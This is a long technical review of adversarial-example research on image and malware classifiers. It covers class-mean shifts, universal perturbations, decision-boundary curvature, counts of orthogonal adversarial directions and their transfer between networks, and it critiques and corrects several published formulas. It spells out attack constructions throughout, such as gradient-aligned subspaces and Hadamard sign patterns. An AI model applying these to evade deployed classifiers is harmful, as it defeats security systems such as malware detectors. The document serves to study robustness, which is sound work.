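A neural network f(x) = w·φ(x) + b has a boundary that is flat only in the space of the features φ(x), so Tramèr and colleagues define a second mean difference, δ_φ, as half the difference between the classes' average feature vectors. Here Δ, which they call an angle, is the cosine between w and δ_φ, so 1 means perfectly aligned and 0 means perpendicular. The argument for linear classifiers carries over, so moving an input's features along δ_φ by about ‖δ_φ‖ is enough, on average, to fool the network.

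An attacker changes pixels, though, and a perturbation defined in one network's feature space is usually useless against another network. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with two networks that compute the same function. The second network's features are a rotated copy of the first's, and its last layer undoes the rotation. Any change to the pixels therefore affects both outputs equally, but a feature change chosen to fool the first network will almost certainly be misaligned with the second network's last layer.

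Theorem 2 of Tramèr and colleagues gives a condition under which the pixel shift r also works in feature space. They split the change that r causes into two perpendicular parts:

φ(x + r) − φ(x) = α·δ_φ + β·δ_φ^⊥

Here δ_φ^⊥ is perpendicular to δ_φ and has the same length. The first part is the useful one. It moves the features towards the other class when −yα is positive, and by half the gap between the means when −yα = 1. The second part can change the score in either direction, so in the worst case it cancels some of the progress. The theorem requires the average useful part to be large enough to cover this loss:

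average of −yα ≥ 1 + c · average of |β|, with c = (1 − Δ)/Δ

Tramèr and colleagues call a feature map that satisfies this condition pseudo-linear in r. For a linear model, φ(x) = x, so β is zero and the condition reduces to ε ≥ ‖δ‖.

The printed value of c is too small. It is based on a maximum cosine of 1 − Δ between w and a direction perpendicular to δ_φ, but the true maximum is √(1 − Δ²). If Δ is 0.6, that cosine can reach 0.8, not 0.4. The constant should therefore be √(1 − Δ²)/Δ, which makes the condition harder to meet for any model whose features are not linear.

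Even with this correction, the theorem shows only that the shifted inputs fool the model with non-zero probability, because its argument is about average scores. If nine out of ten inputs score 1 on the correct side and the tenth scores 10 on the wrong side, the average is on the wrong side, but the model makes only one error.

Some accurate classifiers are immune to the class-mean shift because their features do not preserve it. In a task that Fawzi and colleagues devised, each image has one bright line, which is vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is also slightly brighter in the vertical images, by an amount a, and slightly darker in the horizontal ones. The class means differ only in overall brightness, so the class-mean shift just brightens or dims the whole image. On a 2-by-2 grid with a = 0.05, the average distance to the boundary of an accurate linear classifier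 is at most 0.1. Their quadratic classifier computes

f(x) = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

which multiplies the differences between diagonally opposite pixels. Brightening every pixel equally leaves both differences unchanged, so the class-mean shift never fools this classifier, however large it is. The smallest perturbation that does has length 0.71, enough to alter the direction of the line.

### Tests on digits and malware

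Tramèr and colleagues applied the class-mean shift to 3s and 7s from MNIST with an l2 budget of 4. The shifted digits were still easy to read, but some had a faint trace of the other digit.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary digits | Accuracy after the shift | Δ | Meets the printed condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
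| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

With two classes, guessing gives an accuracy of about 50%, so the shift left three of the four models at chance or worse. The convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole image, kept the most accuracy even though its last layer was the best aligned with the difference in feature means. Its feature map must therefore have protected it, as the theorem would suggest. It still misclassified 24% of the shifted digits, so failing the condition does not make a model safe.

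The linear model got 61% of the shifted digits wrong and the fully connected network got 57% wrong, so at least 18% of the digits must have fooled both. The error rates of the linear model and the convolutional network add up to only 85%, so they may have had no errors in common.

Tramèr and colleagues go further and conclude that attacks transfer between any accurate linear classifier and any accurate quadratic one on this task. They reason that the quadratic feature map meets the condition and that every accurate model they found had a positive Δ. The corrected constant weakens this argument because it raises c from 0.96 to 1.69 for the quadratic model in the table, and they report only that this model passed the original test, without giving α and β. A positive Δ is also not enough by itself, since c grows without limit as Δ approaches zero.

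To extend the method to ten digits, the attacker picks a target digit and shifts the input along the difference between that digit's mean and the mean of the input's true class. With an l-infinity budget of 0.3, this reduced accuracy on the full MNIST task to 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network.

The average malware sample in DREBIN is a list of fractions that corresponds to no actual program. Tramèr and colleagues still shifted apps along the difference in means, then rounded the results to zeros and ones. Together, these steps changed fewer than 10 of the 1,000 features on average. Accuracy fell to 65% for a linear model and 72% for a neural network. In a separate test, flipping 10 features at random did not increase the error rate of their DREBIN networks, so the direction of the shift matters here, as it does for digits.

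### One perturbation for most inputs

The class-mean shift uses a single direction that works on many inputs and on many models. Neither property implies the other. For example, Melamed and colleagues' perturbation works on many inputs to one network but need not fool another. Two identical copies of a network share all their adversarial perturbations, even if each perturbation works on only one input.

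*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) describes a search for single vectors that change a network's label on most images, using ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current vector fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest extra change that succeeds, then shrinks the result to fit the size limit. Unlike the class-mean shift, the final vector is the same for images of every class.

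Each pixel value could change by at most 10 on a scale of 0 to 255. Perturbations made from 10,000 images changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of new images, depending on the network. For one network, a perturbation made from only 500 images, fewer than one per class, still changed the labels of over 30% of new images.

Many images can share a perturbation if the decision boundary near them faces in similar directions. The shortest perturbation that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it meets the boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed this vector for many images, scaled each one to length 1 and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values measure how strongly the columns concentrate along each of a set of perpendicular directions. For a linear classifier with two labels, only one singular value is non-zero, because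 all the vectors lie along a single line. For CaffeNet, an image classifier from the early 2010s, the singular values fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random vectors fell slowly.

To test whether this concentration matters, they picked a random vector of l2 length 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions, out of about 150,000. It changed the labels of 38% of images not used to compute the subspace. A random vector of the same length from the whole input space changed 10%, and the algorithm's own perturbation changed 85%. The subspace therefore contains many useful directions, but some are much better than others.

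That also helps explain why retraining gave little protection. After the researchers retrained one network on images with universal perturbations added, a newly computed perturbation changed 76% of labels, compared with 94% before. A second round of retraining didn't help.

Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, prove that, under the first-order approximation, the shortest perturbation of an input lies in a subspace with no more dimensions than there are classes, because the gradients of the class scores span at most that many dimensions. But the gradients differ between inputs, so the subspaces can differ too. The proof therefore doesn't imply that different inputs share any directions. The matrix of boundary normals measures directly whether they do.

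### Flat and curved boundaries

The boundary normals alone do not account for how small universal perturbations can be. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, worked out how long such a perturbation has to be if the boundary near each input is flat. Suppose every input lies at distance 1 from the boundary and all the normals lie in a subspace with m dimensions. A random unit vector in that subspace typically has a component of about 1/√m along any given normal, so it has to be stretched to a length of roughly √m. To cover all but a share q of inputs, their theorem guarantees a length of

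√(e·m)/q, where e ≈ 2.72

With m = 100 and q = 0.05, this is 330 times the distance to the boundary. Random noise in 150,000 dimensions needs to be around √150,000, or 390, times that distance, so the guarantee is hardly an improvement. The universal perturbations for ImageNet were about a tenth as long as the required noise.

In the flat theorem, the attacker can also choose whether to add or subtract the vector for each input. Without that choice, a fixed vector can fool a linear classifier on only one of two classes, because it moves the other class away from the boundary. The class-mean shift avoids this problem by reversing direction with the label. Choi and Farnia (2022), in *Universal Adversarial Directions*, apply a similar idea to networks by fixing only the direction and choosing the step size for each input. They connect the search for such a direction to principal component analysis,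 which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Their universal directions transferred better between networks than fixed universal vectors did.

The 2017 analysis explains the small perturbations by curvature. If an input moves parallel to a flat boundary at distance 1, it never reaches it. If the boundary bends towards the input, so that it comes closer by κρ² after a sideways move of length ρ, the input crosses it at ρ = 1/√κ. Suppose the boundary bends in this way near almost every input, in all directions of some m-dimensional subspace. A single vector then fools all but a share q of the inputs, with a length of at most

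√(2·ln(2/q)/m)/κ + 1/√κ

The first term accounts for the vector pointing partly away from some inputs' boundaries. With m = 100 and q = 0.05 as before, and a small curvature of κ = 0.01, the length is 37. The theorem makes no assumption about the normals.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this on LeNet, a small convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10 colour photographs. They averaged the boundary's curvature near 100 training images and kept the directions in which it bent most strongly towards the images. Random vectors from the subspace these directions span changed the labels of nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that random noise needs. This was about as good as the earlier algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images, and better than random vectors from the subspace of normals. The boundary was nearly flat in most other directions, so this account is compatible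 with networks that look almost linear when probed at random.

### A bound from gradients

Curvature at the nearest boundary point is hard to measure, so the theorem's assumptions are hard to check fully. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) instead uses conditions on the gradients at the inputs. For a classifier with two labels, it calls a subspace adversarially viable if a substantial part of the gradient lies inside the subspace for most inputs. Specifically, when each gradient is scaled to length 1, its projection onto the subspace must have length at least α for all but a share q of inputs.

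An attacker confined to such a subspace can still move most inputs toward the boundary. An input's distance to the boundary is roughly its score divided by the length of its gradient. If the gradient changes slowly and the budget ε is not too large, the attacker fools the classifier on at least the share of inputs whose estimated distance is below αε/2, minus q and minus the share with very weak gradients.

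When a few directions dominate the gradients, they form a viable subspace. Let s, which is at most 1, be the sum of the k largest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the scaled gradients. For any α below √s, the share q of exceptions is at most (1 − s)/(1 − α²). If s = 0.9 and α = 0.5, at most about 13% of inputs are exceptions, and a budget of four times the estimated distance is enough for the rest. Dohmatob and colleagues computed the gradients of a LeNet trained to distinguish 0s from 8s on 1,000 images. One eigenvalue was far larger than the others, and the fooling rate on test images rose rapidly with the budget when they used only the corresponding direction.

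Another of their theorems applies without any knowledge of the model. If the region with one label is bounded and the inputs are spread evenly through it, a short step in a single direction takes almost all of them outside. For a ball in 784 dimensions, a step of a fifth of the radius in any direction removes at least 98% of the points, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume is close to its surface. Real images are not spread evenly through the region that a classifier assigns to their label. If the theorem's conditions held for real classifiers, any two of them would share adversarial directions, but random noise would also be an effective attack, and experiments on MNIST and ImageNet show that it isn't.

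### Evidence that links inputs and models

Dohmatob and colleagues' bounds and the theorems for flat and curved decision boundaries each apply to a single model. The evidence that perturbations shared across inputs are also shared across models comes from experiments.

The 2016 study by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested each network's universal perturbation on five other networks. The perturbations changed between 39% and 74% of labels, with the highest rates between networks of similar design. The one made for VGG-19 changed at least 53% of labels on every other network. These figures include changes to labels that were already wrong, so they aren't strictly transfer rates.

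The 2017 study suggests a reason for the overlap. It computed the curved subspace separately for LeNet and for another CIFAR-10 network of a different design, then measured the angles between the two subspaces. The smallest angles were close to zero, much smaller than between random subspaces, so the networks shared some curved directions. On ImageNet, VGG-16's boundary also tended to bend towards the images along a direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace. The study concludes that the shared subspace explains why universal perturbations transfer. The overlap makes this plausible, but the study did not test whether perturbations stop transferring when the shared directions are removed.

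Later work builds attacks out of shared directions. *Adversarial Dictionary Learning* writes each input's perturbation as a weighted sum of patterns from a small dictionary that all inputs share. The perturbations transferred well between networks of different designs. In *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off behind this approach: perturbations tailored to one input often fail on other networks, while universal ones fool fewer inputs. They kept the directions fixed but chose new weights for each input, which produced attacks that were both effective and transferable on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

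Liu and Canu (2025), in *The data-driven transferable adversarial space*, use a similar model to study the whole set of directions for a dataset. They add directions with a greedy algorithm and pass each weighted sum of directions through a nonlinear projection. The space they learned on one network also worked on others, and they describe it as model-agnostic. The space from an ordinarily trained network lay inside the space from a network trained to be robust. They infer that adversarial examples come from the distribution of the data.

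This is the most direct evidence that directions shared across a dataset's inputs are also shared across models, but it is only weak evidence of where those directions come from. Liu and Canu's algorithm finds its directions by attacking a trained network, whereas the class-mean shift uses only the data. Networks trained on the same images often also have similar architectures and training methods, so their shared weaknesses could come from any of these.

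## Counting the adversarial directions around one input

The gradient gives an attacker one best direction for each input, but many other directions may also lead to a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues measure how many by finding the largest set of mutually orthogonal perturbations of one input that each stay within the budget and produce a wrong label. Orthogonality matters because a slightly altered copy of a successful perturbation usually succeeds too. Without this requirement, an attacker could collect hundreds of perturbations that all point in nearly the same direction.

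Dohmatob and colleagues point out that even a linear classifier can have more than one orthogonal adversarial direction around an input, although its gradients all lie along a single line. Suppose the boundary is vertical and lies at distance 1 to the right of an input. The vector (1, 0) reaches it by the shortest route. The vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) also reach it, are orthogonal to each other and have length 1.41. In three dimensions, three orthogonal vectors of length 1.73 can reach a flat boundary at distance 1. A larger budget lets the attacker use vectors at a wider angle to the shortest route, so more orthogonal directions can reach the boundary.

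### How many vectors can lean towards one gradient

Lemma 1 of Tramèr and colleagues gives the exact number. Let g be the gradient at an input with n features, and let α be a number greater than 0 and at most 1. Consider sets of orthogonal vectors, each of length at most 1, whose components along the direction of g are all at least α. The largest such set has

k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, n)

members, where the brackets mean rounding down.

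Pythagoras' theorem rules out a larger set. If g is scaled to length 1, its squared components along any set of orthogonal directions add up to at most 1. Each of the k vectors accounts for at least α² of that total, so kα² ≤ 1.

We can build a set of this size from k coordinate axes and the vector z = (1, 1, …, 1)/√k, which has length 1 and a component of 1/√k along every axis. We then rotate the space until z points along the gradient. The rotated axes are still orthogonal, and each has a component of 1/√k along the gradient, which is at least α. Each axis makes an angle of 60 degrees with the gradient when k = 4 and about 78 degrees when k = 25.

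Tramèr and colleagues call this construction the gradient-aligned adversarial subspace method. They scale each of the k vectors to the full perturbation budget and add it to the image. Since they don't know in advance how much the loss has to rise before the label changes, they try several values, run the network on every perturbed image and keep the set that causes the most errors. The count includes only perturbations that caused errors, and the method may miss other adversarial directions.

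### The count depends on distance and budget

Suppose the label changes once the loss has risen by γ. A perturbation of length ε raises the estimated loss by ε times the size of the gradient times the cosine of the angle between them. This product reaches γ when the cosine is at least

α = γ / (ε · ‖∇J‖₂)

Tramèr and colleagues print this fraction upside down. They cannot have computed their results that way, because the inverted α is at least 1 whenever an attack is possible, and the lemma would then allow at most one perturbation. The count shrinks as γ grows and grows with the budget, but they describe both relationships in reverse. A larger budget can never reduce the count, since every perturbation that fits a small budget also fits a larger one.

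If the boundary is flat and lies at distance d along the gradient, the loss has to rise by d·‖∇J‖₂. Then α is d/ε, and the count is

k ≈ (ε/d)²

rounded down, and never more than the number of features. Doubling the budget quadruples the count. The table gives examples for two distances and two budgets, with the widest angle from the gradient at which a perturbation can still reach the boundary.

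| Budget | Distance to the boundary | Widest angle | Orthogonal directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 81° | 44 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 71° | 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.75 | 73° | 11 |
| 2.5 | 1.64 | 49° | 2 |

A distance of 0.75 reproduces the average count of 44 adversarial directions that Tramèr and colleagues found on an MNIST network with a budget of 5. In a separate experiment, they measured an average distance of 1.64 to an MNIST network's boundary in the adversarial direction, which would give only 9. Both results can be right even if the boundary is flat, because a few images very close to the boundary can greatly raise the average count. For example, two images at distances of 0.5 and 2.78 have an average distance of 1.64, but their counts are 100 and 3.

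The count therefore depends on the perturbation budget as well as the model. The same network and image can have 44 adversarial directions at one budget and 11 at half that budget. Giving the number of dimensions in the space of adversarial examples means little without also giving the budget. A budget of 5 is large for MNIST.

### A cone around the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues describe their orthogonal perturbations as spanning a subspace of adversarial inputs. This can't be literally true under the first-order approximation, because a linear subspace contains the negative of each of its vectors, and if a perturbation r raises the estimated loss by γ, then −r lowers it by γ.

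Combinations with non-negative weights, however, are always harmful. Let r₁ to r_k be orthogonal perturbations of length ε that each raise the estimated loss by at least γ, and combine them as

r = c₁r₁ + … + c_k r_k, with every cᵢ ≥ 0

For r to have length ε as well, the squares of the weights must add up to 1. No weight can then exceed 1, so the weights add up to at least 1, and r raises the loss by at least γ. The equal mixture of all k vectors raises the loss the most, because it points along the gradient. The guarantee fails if the weights have mixed signs. For instance, the difference between two of the method's vectors leaves the estimated loss unchanged.

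A convex cone is a set that contains all non-negative combinations of its members. If the boundary is flat, the directions that reach it within the budget form a round cone centred on the gradient, and the widest angle in the table is the angle between the cone's axis and its edge. The cone has as many dimensions as the input space, so the count of 44 measures its width rather than its dimension. It still covers very few of the possible directions: in 784 dimensions, only about one random direction in 80,000 has the required cosine of at least 0.15 with the gradient, which puts it within about 81 degrees. This is why random noise can be almost harmless to a network with dozens of orthogonal adversarial directions.

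Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, corrected the earlier description of adversarial perturbations as a subspace. They note that every subspace contains the zero vector, which is not adversarial, and that the perturbations may instead form a cone whose dimension varies with the perturbation budget.

Tramèr and colleagues drew random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by their vectors, and 99% of them fooled the source network. If the network were linear and the samples included weights of both signs, at most half could have succeeded, and with 44 vectors that only just reach the boundary, about 16% would have. Either the samples used mostly positive weights, or the network's boundary curves so that opposite perturbations both cross it. The paper describes them only as random samples from the spanned space, so the 99% is not evidence that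 the whole subspace is adversarial.

### Counts for digits and malware

The average count of 44.28 comes from a two-layer fully connected network. Its most vulnerable images had more than 200 orthogonal directions, which under the flat-boundary formula puts them within about 0.35 of the boundary. A convolutional network averaged 15.18 directions at the same budget. Random samples from the spaces those directions spanned succeeded 80% of the time, a lower rate than for the fully connected network. Only some of the adversarial directions also fooled a second network.

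Tramèr and colleagues tried two other methods on the fully connected network, and both found far fewer directions. One adds the loss function's curvature to the first-order approximation, finds the most damaging perturbation, and then repeats the search among vectors orthogonal to those already found. For this test they replaced the network's ReLUs with a smooth function, since a ReLU network has no curvature within each of its linear pieces. The method found 1.00 direction per image. Its first solution lay almost exactly along the gradient, so the remaining vectors were orthogonal to the gradient and hardly raised the loss. The gradient-aligned method avoids this problem by dividing the gradient's effect equally among all the vectors.

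The other method searches only the region around the image in which the network is exactly linear. It finds a perturbation there by convex optimisation, which computers can do reliably, and then searches for another one orthogonal to it. This gave an average of 2.58 directions, although one image had 47. On a deeper network with the same budget, Tramèr and colleagues found no adversarial perturbation this way for any test image, while the fast gradient sign method always found one. The network's linear pieces were apparently too small to contain adversarial examples, but the gradient computed in one piece still pointed in a useful direction beyond it.

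DREBIN needed a different approach because its features are zeros and ones. Tramèr and colleagues ranked the features by their estimated effect on the label and divided the most influential ones into groups of at most ten, with roughly equal total effects. Perturbations that flip different groups are orthogonal because they share no features. At least one group fooled the network for 89% of apps, and the average number of successful groups was 42. With ten flips each, 42 groups would use 420 of the 1,000 features, so the network's weakness was spread over a large part of the feature list.

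In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) identified a flaw in the MNIST counts. Tramèr and colleagues clip pixel values to the range from 0 to 1 after adding a perturbation, which can change the perturbation's direction. For two black pixels, the perturbations (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1) are orthogonal, but clipping turns the second into (0.1, 0) because a pixel can't become darker than black. The two perturbations are then only 45 degrees apart. This happens very often because most MNIST pixels are already fully black or fully white. When Paiton and colleagues applied the gradient-aligned method to 100 digits, no pair of clipped perturbations was exactly orthogonal.

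They conclude that the subspaces in the original study are ill-defined. This doesn't affect the lemma or the finding that many different perturbations fool the network. But 44 can no longer be taken as the number of orthogonal perturbations, and the true number within the valid pixel range could be lower.

### When the budget applies to each pixel

The construction with rotated axes does not work for an l-infinity budget, because rotation changes the size of a vector's largest entry. Tramèr and colleagues left this case as an open problem, and *Ensemble Adversarial Training* solved it for certain numbers of directions.

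As in the fast gradient sign method, every pixel changes by the full ε, so the only choice is whether to follow or oppose the sign of each gradient entry. To find k orthogonal perturbations of this kind, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues use a regular Hadamard matrix. This is a square table of +1s and −1s whose rows are mutually orthogonal and each add up to √k. For k = 4, the rows can be

(−1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, −1)

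For k = 4, the construction divides the pixels at random into four equal groups, one for each perturbation. Each perturbation opposes the gradient's signs in its own group and follows them in the other three. Because it follows the gradient on three quarters of the pixels and opposes it on one quarter, it has on average half the effect of the full sign step. With k = 100, each perturbation follows the gradient on 55% of the pixels and has a tenth of the full effect.

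Each of the k perturbations has 1/√k of the effect of the full step, as it does for an l2 budget, and the paper proves that no set of k such perturbations can all align better with the signed gradient. In a simpler method, each perturbation would follow the gradient in one group of pixels and leave the rest unchanged. Those perturbations are also orthogonal, but each has only 1/k of the full effect, or a hundredth for k = 100. The main restriction on the Hadamard construction is that regular Hadamard matrices exist only for some sizes. The experiments used sizes 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100.

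Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues applied the method to 500 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with perturbation limits of 4, 10 and 16 on the 256-step scale of pixel values. On Inception v3, a standard image classifier, 30% of the images had more than 50 orthogonal adversarial directions.

Another test used a version of the same network that had undergone adversarial training with a one-step attack. At the two larger budgets, about 80% of images had no adversarial direction aligned with the gradient, while most of the others had at least 90. Images with a count of zero could still be vulnerable, because training had produced sharp bends in the loss close to the images, and the gradient at an image no longer indicated where the loss rose further out. At a budget of 16, an ordinary one-step attack fooled this network on 26.6% of images. The attack fooled it on 64.8% when it began with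 a small random step, which moves the image away from the bends before the gradient is computed. Any count based on the gradient can therefore make a network look much more robust than it is.

### Fifty directions in succession

Paiton and colleagues search for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, then the shortest one orthogonal to both, and so on, without relying on the gradient at the image. They enforce the pixel limits during the search, so no clipping is necessary afterwards. They record the distance to the boundary in each direction instead of fixing a budget and counting directions.

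The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and two network designs, ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet. Each design had an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The search found 50 orthogonal directions for every image and stopped there only to save computing time. The distance to the boundary grew slowly, mostly over the first few directions.

The accuracy figures for ResNet-50 show the growth between the first and tenth directions. The table gives the share of the 100 images whose label changed within each l2 distance.

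| Distance | Ordinary network, first direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A linear classifier could not produce these results. With two labels, every direction orthogonal to the shortest perturbation runs parallel to the boundary. With ten labels, there are nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong label, so a search that always took the shortest remaining perturbation would run out of directions after nine. The ordinary ResNet-50 had a tenth direction within 0.25 for 89% of images, and dozens more, so its boundary must bend or fold around the images.

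To measure the bending, Paiton and colleagues trained versions of the networks with smooth activation functions and calculated the boundary's curvature around 50 images. At every point they measured, the boundary curved towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. It curved more strongly within the subspaces their search had found than within random ones. In the ordinary networks, the boundary near adversarial examples curved away from the image on average. Paiton and colleagues also argue that earlier curvature formulas, including those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, were inaccurate, so measurements from different papers may not be comparable.

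Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and flattened it. This training made far more difference than the choice between the two network designs. The perturbations for the adversarially trained network became visible at around the 20th direction, while those for the ordinary network were still hard to see at the 50th.

Paiton and colleagues also tested whether the boundary stays close between the directions they found. Within each subspace, they drew 100 random directions, combining the original ones with positive and negative weights, and searched along each for the boundary. The distances varied smoothly and were seldom much greater than along the original directions. They take this as evidence against an early suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples are isolated points. It is good evidence that adversarial examples form large connected regions,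 but it doesn't show that the boundary is close everywhere in the subspace, because they report distances only where the boundary lay within the valid pixel range. For the ordinary network, as few as 40% of the random directions in some subspaces reached the boundary within that range.

Results on MNIST were less clear. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of digits, and the perturbations were much longer than on CIFAR-10. In the six-dimensional subspaces of the ordinary network, the boundary lay outside the valid pixel range in 90% of random directions. These results do not necessarily contradict the count of 44 from Tramèr and colleagues, because a search that takes the shortest perturbation first leaves little of the gradient's effect for later directions. The pixel limits also made the search harder, so it may have missed some directions. Still, the results suggest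 that the space of valid adversarial digits is smaller and more irregular than the original counts implied.

### Attacks confined to a random subspace

Another way to measure the size of the adversarial region is to restrict the attacker to a random subspace and see how often attacks still succeed. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) did this in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, using networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most of their tests, the attacker could change only a random selection of pixel values, and took repeated gradient steps within that selection while staying within a perturbation budget.

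In the linear picture, a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space contains, on average, m/n of the gradient's squared length. An l2 attacker confined to that subspace therefore has to move about √(n/m) times as far as an unrestricted attacker to reach a flat boundary. With an l-infinity budget, the effect of an attack is the budget times the sum of the absolute gradient entries over the pixels it may change, so an attacker limited to m random pixels needs a budget about n/m times as large.

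The experiments matched both predictions closely. For each type of budget, Godfrey and colleagues plotted the success rate against the budget for subspaces of many sizes. The curves became almost identical when the researchers multiplied the l2 budget by √(m/n) or the l-infinity budget by m/n. On ImageNet, an attacker who controls a random tenth of the 150,528 pixel values therefore needs about three times the l2 budget, or ten times the l-infinity budget, to do as well as one who controls them all.

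Godfrey and colleagues also report that success fell significantly only when the subspace had less than about 10% of the dimensions. Their scaling rule implies that this threshold depends on the budget. If a tenth of the l-infinity budget would fool a network when the attack can change every pixel, the full budget is enough when it can change only a tenth of them. With a smaller budget, success would start to fall at larger subspace sizes. Their success rates also include images the network already misclassified before the attack.

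The scaling rule has a direct connection to the count of orthogonal directions. In the linear picture, an attacker confined to a random subspace succeeds when ε is at least d·√(n/m), which is the same as

m ≥ n · (d/ε)² ≈ n/k

where k is the count. If an MNIST digit has 44 orthogonal adversarial directions, a typical random subspace with about 18 of the 784 dimensions already contains an adversarial perturbation. If it has 9, the subspace needs about 84. A high count therefore means that an attacker can succeed with control over only a small part of the input.

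Godfrey and colleagues see their results as support for the view that adversarial examples come from nearly linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. Paiton and colleagues found strong curvature, which seems to conflict with that view, but they found it along 50 successive directions chosen so that the boundary was unusually close. They found much less curvature in random subspaces, the kind that Godfrey and colleagues tested. A linear approximation can predict average success in random subspaces and still miss many of the directions that a determined attacker would find.

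### Removing a subspace from an attack

If adversarial perturbations depend on a small number of dimensions, removing those dimensions should make the perturbations harmless. Johnson and Rim (2026) tested this in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, using a convolutional network for MNIST with 99.48% test accuracy.

The method estimates the subspace without computing a gradient with respect to the image. For each ReLU layer, it takes the negative numbers that the layer removes and passes them backwards through the weights of all the earlier layers, ignoring the ReLUs in between. This produces one pattern of pixels per ReLU layer. The method gets its name from an equivalent description in which each layer's effect involves a Householder reflection, which flips a vector across a flat surface. With its pooling steps rewritten as ReLU layers, the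 network has seven ReLU layers, so each image's subspace has at most seven dimensions out of 784.

Johnson and Rim then ran AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, with an l2 budget of a tenth of each image's l2 norm, or about 0.92 for a typical digit. The attacks lowered the network's accuracy by 28.01 percentage points. When they removed the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace, the drop was 9.20 points. When they instead removed the part that lay in a random seven-dimensional subspace, the drop was 25.42 points.

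The seven dimensions matter more than random ones, but they don't contain the whole attack. A random subspace of that size holds less than 1% of a typical perturbation's squared length, yet removing it still made some of the attacks fail. Many of the perturbations must have ended only just past the boundary, so losing even a small part of their effect restored the correct label.

Johnson and Rim also attacked along each of the seven patterns separately, in both directions. Even with perturbations up to three times the original budget, this lowered accuracy by only 7.79 points, compared with 1.88 for random vectors. Mixtures of the patterns might lower it further. But the patterns do not depend on the correct label, and they describe where the network's output is sensitive, which is not always where the nearest boundary lies. The experiments also cover only one dataset.

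Johnson and Rim cite the low dimension that Tramèr and colleagues estimated as a reason to expect such a small subspace to be enough. But the number of orthogonal adversarial directions around an input can differ from the number of dimensions one must remove to make them harmless. A linear classifier can have 44 orthogonal adversarial perturbations around an input, and removing a single dimension, the gradient's, makes them all harmless, because only that component moves the input towards the boundary.

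## How many adversarial directions two models share

A perturbation that fools the source model helps an attacker only if it also fools the target. Tramèr and colleagues therefore tested whether the orthogonal perturbations they had found around each input also fooled a second model. For one pair of MNIST networks, with an l2 budget of 5, about 25 perturbations per image fooled both. They report this number in their abstract as the dimension of the space of adversarial examples, and later work often repeats it.

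### The experiment behind the figure of 25

Both networks in this pair were fully connected, and the target had more layers than the source. The gradient-aligned method, which builds orthogonal vectors that all point partly along the source's gradient, found an average of 44.28 directions per image that fooled the source, of which an average of 24.87 also fooled the target. Two convolutional networks shared far fewer. The table also includes results for the other search methods and the malware experiment.

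| Models | Search method | Directions found on the source | Directions that also fooled the target | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | Gradient-aligned | 44.28 | 24.87 | 56% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | Gradient-aligned | 15.18 | 2.24 | 15% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Convex optimisation | 2.58 | 0.45 | 17% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | Second-order | 1.00 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Fully connected, DREBIN | Groups of flipped features | 42 | 22 | 52% |

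The number of shared directions found depends heavily on the search method. On the fully connected MNIST networks, the three methods found an average of 24.87, 0.45 and 0.95 shared directions.

The convex method, which stays within the region where the source is exactly linear, found at least one adversarial perturbation for 93% of images. A single perturbation transferred only 17% of the time, compared with 95% for the fast gradient method. For 70% of images, none of the perturbations that fooled the source fooled the target. Tramèr and colleagues note that the convex method may find smaller perturbations than the fast gradient method. Many of its perturbations therefore probably ended just past the source's boundary.

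Between the convolutional networks, a single step along the gradient transferred about 69% of the time, but only 15% of the orthogonal directions did. A step along any one of 15 orthogonal directions makes only about a quarter as much progress towards the source's boundary as a gradient step of the same length. It can be just long enough to fool the source but too short to reach the target's boundary, even when the gradient step would cross both.

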